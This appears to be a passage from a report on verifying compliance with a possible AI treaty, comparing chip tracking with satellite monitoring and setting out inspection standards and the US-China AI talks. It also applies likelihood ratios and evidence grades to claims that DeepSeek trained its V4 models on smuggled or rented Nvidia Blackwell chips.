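Scher and Thiergart favor tracking chips because a search could miss a training run divided among small sites. For example, twenty sites with 5,000 H100s each would have 100,000 in total. Electricity use might not reveal the sites either, because naval reactors could power them. The United States alone has at least 100 of these reactors, each able to supply tens of megawatts or more.

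Chips are also closer to what an AI treaty would regulate, and few factories can make AI chips. Scher and Thiergart put the number at fewer than 20, which inspectors could watch much more easily than thousands of data centers.

The main argument against relying on chips is that many have already left the factory. Wasil and colleagues call these "legacy hardware" and suggest retrofitting them or phasing them out. Tracking also requires help from every country that makes advanced chips. Inspectors would need access to the Chinese plants that produce Huawei's Ascends, whereas anyone can buy a picture of Ulanqab without China's permission. The Megaspeed case shows that chips are hard to track once they reach a reseller, even with customs records and Nvidia's own visits.

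The smaller the violation, the more accurate chip tracking has to be. SemiAnalysis put Huawei's 2025 output at 805,000 Ascend chips, so 5,000 missing chips would be 0.6 percent of one year's production. Inspectors whose count was off by 1 percent couldn't detect that loss. To match 100,000 H100s, a state would need about 132,000 of Huawei's 910C chips, or roughly 16 percent of that year's output, and a reasonably good count would reveal a gap that large. Chip tracking is therefore better at finding a large program spread over many small sites than at finding one small site.

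Satellite images, by contrast, can reveal a single large site even if nobody knows where its chips came from. Scher and Thiergart recommend monitoring both chips and data centers, but say that watching data centers may be enough where the parties have little reason to cheat. Chip makers keep most of their serial numbers and customer lists private, so an outsider's search will usually begin with a site.

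### From an open-source finding to an inspection

How much an image proves could depend on what an AI treaty regulates. Suppose states had to declare every data center with more than 10 megawatts of IT power, and an open-source group found an undeclared hall and estimated from its cooling that it had 30. With Epoch AI's usual error, there is an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 21 and 43 megawatts, so the hall is very likely over the threshold. The image would then be strong evidence of a violation, because the state had to declare the hall. If the treaty instead limited the size of training runs, the same image would be almost no evidence of a violation.

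The deadline for declaring a site also affects how early outsiders can check a declaration. The IAEA's older rule normally required a state to submit a new facility's design 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so a satellite could photograph a half-built plant years before the state had to declare it. The current rule requires the first information as soon as the state decides to build. If an AI treaty set an early deadline, outsiders could compare the list of declared sites with satellite images from the day land clearing began.

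The finding also has to be specific enough for an inspector to act on. Wasil and colleagues note that an inspection under the nuclear test ban, which has not entered into force, could cover up to 1,000 square kilometers. In most industrial regions, that area would hold hundreds of ordinary buildings, so a request to inspect a data center should name one building. The claim that DeepSeek's chips were in Inner Mongolia would be far too vague. A useful request would include the coordinates, dated images from at least two satellites, the part of the declaration the images contradict, possible innocent explanations, and what the inspector should look for inside.

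The standard of proof should depend on what the finding will be used to justify. If missing a violation would be 20 times as bad as making an unnecessary visit, a visit is worthwhile whenever the chance of a violation is above 1 in 21, or about 5 percent. Publicly accusing a state would require a chance above 90 percent if a false accusation were nine times as bad as failing to make a true one. These ratios are illustrative, but an open-source finding could easily be strong enough to justify a visit and still be far too weak to justify an accusation.

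With such a low standard, most inspections would find nothing, but a year of them could still be effective. New START, a nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed 18 inspections a year. If an AI treaty allowed the same number and each tip had an independent 10 percent chance of being right, inspectors would typically find no violation on about 16 of the 18 visits, but they would have an 85 percent chance of finding at least one violation a year (1 − 0.9¹⁸).

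States might still resist such a low standard, because a rival could use weak or planted evidence to get inside a competitor's data center. Harack and colleagues describe the underlying problem as a trade-off between transparency and security. One answer is to limit what inspectors can see, for example by letting them read the serial numbers on a random sample of chips without seeing any code or weights. Another is to make some visits routine, so that a visit doesn't imply an accusation. The IAEA already had a right to inspect the uranium at Isfahan, so the images only had to make the visit more urgent. At an undeclared site, open-source evidence would have to establish more, because it might have to support a challenge inspection, which the Chemical Weapons Convention allows a member to request at short notice when it suspects a violation.

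A treaty also has to specify what happens if the state refuses. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty could count refusal as a violation of its procedures, and that in nuclear verification people may presume a state that refuses is hiding something. In June 2025, the IAEA's governing board found Iran in "non-compliance" because Iran had repeatedly failed since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities. The board didn't have to prove that Iran was building a weapon. But the finding came about six years after the agency had identified its questions, and an operator could move a hall full of chips in far less time.

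### The US-China talks

The United States and China have not agreed to anything of this kind. After their summit in September 2026, they announced a dialogue on AI that was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The passages from the two governments' statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) do not mention verification or inspections.

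In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the US and China had begun a dialogue on AI and that he expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). Exchanging testing methods would not give either country access to the other's data centers.

Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect a system for reporting incidents but no comprehensive agreement on AI. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to share with each other. A report sent through the channel would still be a third-party claim, and outsiders could check it only if one of the governments published enough detail to identify a place, a date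 or a model.

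## Weighing the evidence and stating a finding

Many articles say DeepSeek trained its V4 models on Blackwell chips, but most go back to three origins: the unnamed people who spoke to The Information in December 2025, the American official who spoke to Reuters in February 2026, and DePue's November analysis of the published weights. A checker who counted articles instead of origins would think the case much stronger than it is.

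### Tracing reports to their origin

The Straits Times and other outlets printed the same Reuters text about the February claim, so they count as one source. Retellings can be worse than duplicates because details change. Punto Informatico's *DeepSeek ha usato le GPU Blackwell aggirando il ban* put the data center in "Mongolia", a different country, and turned a possible violation of export rules into a definite one. Months later, Forkast used the word "confirmed" for what the official said in February. Someone who read these articles in order might think the evidence had become stronger, although nobody had added any.

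A finding from October 2026 changed in a similar way. The Israeli security firm Lava found monitoring software on the internet that showed the chips in each machine without requiring a password. Thirty-two of the chips were B300s, a Blackwell model, at internet addresses that appeared to be in China. According to The Vanguard's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026), Lava cautioned that such a location "is not definitive", since traffic can pass through China while the hardware is elsewhere. Lava's post didn't name a carrier, and the link to the state-owned company China Telecom came from The Information. Tom's Hardware put both the carrier and the illegality in its headline, *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. A checker should quote Lava's version with its caveats.

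The official wouldn't discuss the grounds for the claim, so an outsider can't tell whether it is independent of The Information's report. The official also said that DeepSeek had probably improved the model by using the output of American models, which OpenAI and Anthropic had already alleged. But the official, who is unnamed, is the only source for the Inner Mongolia location.

DePue's analysis is independent of both, because it uses files that DeepSeek itself published.

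### Likelihood ratios

Before judging a piece of evidence, a checker should write down the explanations that compete with the claim, and estimate how likely the evidence would be under each. The order matters, because almost any evidence can seem to fit an explanation that the checker already prefers. The comparison can be put as a number:

Likelihood ratio = chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if a rival explanation is true

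New odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A ratio of 1 means that the evidence doesn't help to choose between the two explanations, however well it fits the claim.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a checker thinks there is a 20 percent chance that DeepSeek had a hall with Blackwells in Inner Mongolia in early 2026, which is odds of 1 to 4. The checker then finds DeepSeek's job ads for data center staff in Ulanqab. Such ads might have a 60 percent chance of appearing if DeepSeek already had the hall, and a 50 percent chance if it was only planning to build there. The ads are therefore 1.2 times as likely if the hall existed, which raises the odds to 1.2 to 4 and the probability to 23 percent. The real ads may be even weaker evidence about Inner Mongolia, since TechNode reports that DeepSeek was recruiting for the same team in Beijing and Hangzhou.

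Suppose the checker finds a bank filing that lists Blackwell serial numbers at a DeepSeek hall in Ulanqab. Few companies pledge their chips to a bank, so the chance of finding such a filing might be only 2 percent even if the hall existed. But if the chance were 0.02 percent without the hall, perhaps because of a forgery, the ratio would be 100 and the probability would rise from 20 to 96 percent. Evidence can therefore be very strong even if a true claim would seldom produce it. Failing to find such a filing would barely lower the probability, since the search would probably fail even if the hall existed.

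A checker can multiply ratios only if the pieces of evidence are independent. Suppose The Information's report and the official's statement each have a ratio of 5, and the checker starts at even odds. If the two are independent, the combined ratio is 25 and the claim has a 96 percent probability of being true. If the official was repeating The Information's sources, the statement adds nothing and the probability is 83 percent. An outsider who can't tell whether the two are independent should give a figure between 83 and 96 percent.

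### Five explanations for DeepSeek-V4-Flash

The table applies this to the fingerprint in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the smaller V4 model, where DePue's evidence is strongest. All the starting percentages are invented. The 70 percent allows for runs in which training erases the trace, and the 0.1 percent allows for a mistake in DePue's method that his tests on real chips didn't catch.

| Explanation | Before | Chance of the fingerprint | After |
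|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwells in Inner Mongolia did the training | 20% | 70% | 31% |
| Blackwells elsewhere in China did the training | 15% | 70% | 23% |
| Rented Blackwells abroad did the training | 25% | 70% | 38% |
| Blackwells generated the starting values, and other chips did the training | 5% | 70% | 8% |
| DeepSeek used no Blackwells | 35% | 0.1% | Under 1% |

To get the last column, the checker multiplies the two numbers in each row and divides each product by the sum of all the products. The probability that the training ran on Blackwells, wherever they were, rises from 60 to 92 percent.

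The fingerprint does almost nothing to locate the chips. The probability of Inner Mongolia rises from 20 to 31 percent only because the last explanation has nearly dropped out, and the ratio between Inner Mongolia and a rented hall abroad stays at 20 to 25. It is reasonable to trust the official more about the place after the official turned out to be right about the chips, but the rise to 31 percent already includes that extra trust, so raising the figure again would be double counting.

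A checker needs other evidence to decide whether a cluster was smuggled or rented, and the public evidence supports both possibilities. ServerNews' *Японское неооблако Datasection предоставит китайской Tencent десятки тысяч подсанкционных чипов NVIDIA B200/B300* relays a Financial Times report that Tencent, a Chinese technology group, is the only user of a data center near Osaka filled with Blackwells, with a deal for access to a large part of about 15,000 of them. The Japanese owner says Nvidia and the US Commerce Department approved this use. Unemployment Labs cites a Wall Street Journal report of about 36,000 Blackwells being installed in Malaysia for ByteDance. DePue's best estimate is that V4-Pro, the larger V4 model, would have needed no more than 2,500 Blackwells, so a Chinese developer could plausibly have rented enough.

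Smuggling on that scale is plausible too. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* mentions an Epoch AI analysis that found trade figures consistent with more than $3 billion of advanced chips entering China illegally through Malaysia between April 2024 and June 2025. That amount would buy tens of thousands of chips, but it doesn't show which developers got them.

The fourth explanation deserves more than a passing mention. According to AI Proem's *What DeepSeek V4 means for Huawei and Nvidia*, Huawei said that its chips did part of the training of V4-Flash, the model with the clearest Blackwell fingerprint. DeepSeek hasn't disclosed which chips it used. Since it may have used different chips for different stages, the finding should be that DeepSeek probably pre-trained the model on Blackwells, not that it used only Blackwells.

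PhoneArena's *Is China's DeepSeek using smuggled GPUs to train its next-gen AI model?* (2025) reports that DeepSeek denied using Blackwells and said it was training its next model on Nvidia H800s and Huawei 910Cs. The article doesn't quote the denial or give its source, so a checker should find the original before giving it any weight. If DeepSeek did say this about V4-Flash, the fingerprint is strong evidence against the denial, because an H800 would have left the Hopper layout.

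### Looking for a site

As of early December 2026, no public image, record or report seems to tie DeepSeek's Blackwells to a particular building. Three findings come close enough that someone might make the connection anyway.

The first is the data center in Shanghai where a company pledged a rack of 72 Blackwells to a bank. IBTimes UK's *NVIDIA-Powered Servers Surface at Alice Huang-Linked China Site* reports that a second company, Shanghai Kezhan, described a GB200 server there when it took out a loan in late 2025. V4-Pro's fingerprint fits both kinds of machine. But nothing in the filings concerns DeepSeek, Shanghai is about 1,300 kilometers from Ulanqab, and 72 chips are 3 percent of the 2,500 that V4-Pro may have needed. The site may hold many more chips, since the filings list only equipment pledged as collateral, but that is a reason to keep looking rather than evidence about DeepSeek.

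The 32 B300s that Lava found have the right layout for V4-Flash. Lava counted 374 Blackwells of four models at internet addresses that appeared to be in China, and about 86 percent of them were in groups of eight, the server size that The Information's sources said smugglers preferred. But 32 B300s are only about 2 to 3 percent of the 1,000 to 1,500 chips in DePue's best estimate for V4-Flash. Lava also looked in October, long after DeepSeek released the model. The monitoring software gave each chip's unique identifier, which Nvidia might be able to match to a particular sale. Investigators would learn more from that match than from the internet addresses.

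The third is Ulanqab itself. Antena 3's *China vrea să construiască cel mai mare centru de date din lume*, a Romanian summary of a CNN report, says companies plan nearly 90 data centers in the city. If one of the 90 were DeepSeek's and a checker had no other information, each would have about a 1 percent chance of being the right one. CNN's reporters saw company names on the buildings, including Huawei's and VNET's, so a photograph from the street could be more useful for identifying the user than any satellite image. The campus DeepSeek is planning there can't be the place, because DeepSeek doesn't expect to open it before late 2027.

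### Grades and the verdict on the February claim

Readers can't do much with a list of likelihood ratios, so a checker needs a few terms with fixed meanings. The 75 percent cut-off used below is a convention, and a checker who uses a different one should publish it with the finding.

| Grade | Rule |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | Independent evidence agrees, or outsiders have repeated a decisive test, and no rival explanation is still plausible |
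| Probable | The evidence puts the chance at 75 percent or more, but a serious rival or an unrepeated test remains |
| Consistent | The evidence fits the proposition and a serious rival about equally well |
| Unsupported | The only support is a statement whose basis outsiders can't examine |
| Contradicted | Reliable evidence exists that could hardly exist if the proposition were true |

"Consistent" causes the most trouble because readers tend to take it as mild support. It is safest to name the rival explanation in the same sentence, as in "consistent with smuggling and equally with lawful rental". An "unsupported" claim may still be true. The official may have had excellent intelligence, and a later leak or indictment could change the finding to "confirmed" in a day.

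Investigators should also report the grade separately from the quality of the evidence behind it. Two findings can both be graded probable, one based on a test that anyone can repeat and the other on six unnamed sources, and readers should know what kind of evidence supports each.

| Proposition | Grade | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek had a data center in Inner Mongolia | Consistent | The job ads fit an existing site and a planned one |
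| It was running during the training | Unsupported | Nobody has named a building to check |
| It held Blackwells | Unsupported | Only the official has said so |
| DeepSeek generated V4-Flash's starting values on Blackwells | Probable, close to confirmed | The B300 test, which outsiders have yet to repeat in full |
| DeepSeek trained V4 on Blackwells | Probable | Developers normally generate the starting values on the machines that do the training |
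| The training took place in Inner Mongolia | Unsupported | The fingerprint would be the same abroad |
| The training took place at the planned Ulanqab campus | Contradicted | The campus won't run before late 2027 |
| Somebody broke export law | Consistent | The chips may have been smuggled or lawfully rented |

The first row combines two of the claim's seven propositions, that the site exists and that it is DeepSeek's, because they can't be tested separately until someone identifies a building. The row on starting values could move up once an outsider publishes a successful rerun of the B300 test. Proof that DeepSeek had V4's Blackwells in China could move the last row too. It would make a violation probable because, as Unemployment Labs notes, nobody has reported an American license to export these chips there.

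Neither of the official's predictions came true as stated. DeepSeek didn't remove every sign of Blackwells, and the public claim about training on Huawei chips came from Huawei and covered only part of the training. But nobody had published DePue's method when DeepSeek released V4, so the company may have removed every sign it knew about. The official may therefore have been right about DeepSeek's intentions.

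A short public finding could read: "DeepSeek probably pre-trained V4 on Blackwell chips. We don't know where the chips were. The evidence fits rented data centers abroad as well as it fits data centers in China. We found no publicly checkable evidence that the chips were in Inner Mongolia or that DeepSeek broke export law. This finding is based on evidence available up to 5 December 2026."

### Keeping the evidence

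That finding needs a date because sources change. The Vanguard USA says DePue's report was revised on 12 November, the day he published it. *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell*, an early article on the report, says the clusters for Kimi K3 and V4-Pro could have cost $200 million to $300 million each, whereas the later text gives $150 million to $200 million for the largest one. Someone who quoted the first figure without saving the page could not show that it had ever been there.

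A checker should save each page, image and file on the day of use, both in a public web archive and as a private copy, and record the address, the date and time, and the file's hash. Publishing the list of hashes early helps answer a later accusation that the checker altered the evidence.

Model weights need the same care. Cunningham mentions that DeepSeek released new weights for V4-Flash at the end of July, with more post-training than the April version. Two people testing "V4-Flash" could therefore get different results because they downloaded different versions.

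The published finding should include the calculations and every assumption that affects the answer. For a capacity estimate, these assumptions would be the fan count, cooling type, overheads and chip type. A reader who disagrees with one of them can then change it and see whether the conclusion still holds.

### Replies, corrections and harm

Before publishing, a checker should ask the companies concerned to respond to specific questions. Bloomberg, for example, sent Gigabyte a serial number that the company could look up, though Gigabyte at first declined to say who had bought the Shanghai rack. A general question about smuggling would probably have produced only a general denial. A checker could ask DeepSeek which chips generated V4-Flash's starting values and which country those chips were in.

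Articles that say Gigabyte wouldn't discuss the sale were out of date within days, when the company traced the equipment to a Malaysian customer. When a finding changes, the checker should add a dated correction, keep the old wording visible, and tell anyone known to have relied on the original finding. If a grade changes, the correction should name the new evidence that caused the change.

Some evidence can hurt people if it is published in full. According to Antena 3, guards at the construction sites in Ulanqab's Bayin industrial park scan workers' faces at the entrance. The operators may have a record of who was inside and when, so an interior photograph with a known date could lead them to the person who took it. Removing the name and metadata isn't enough if the angle shows where the photographer stood. It may be better to describe what the picture shows, let a second analyst examine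 it in private, and give the finding a lower grade because the public can't check it.

Site security requires a similar judgment. Publishing the coordinates of a large campus adds little risk in peacetime because its outline is already on public maps. But if a report published unprotected monitoring addresses like those Lava found, an attacker could use them the same day. The chip models and counts are enough to support the finding, and the addresses can go privately to the operators.
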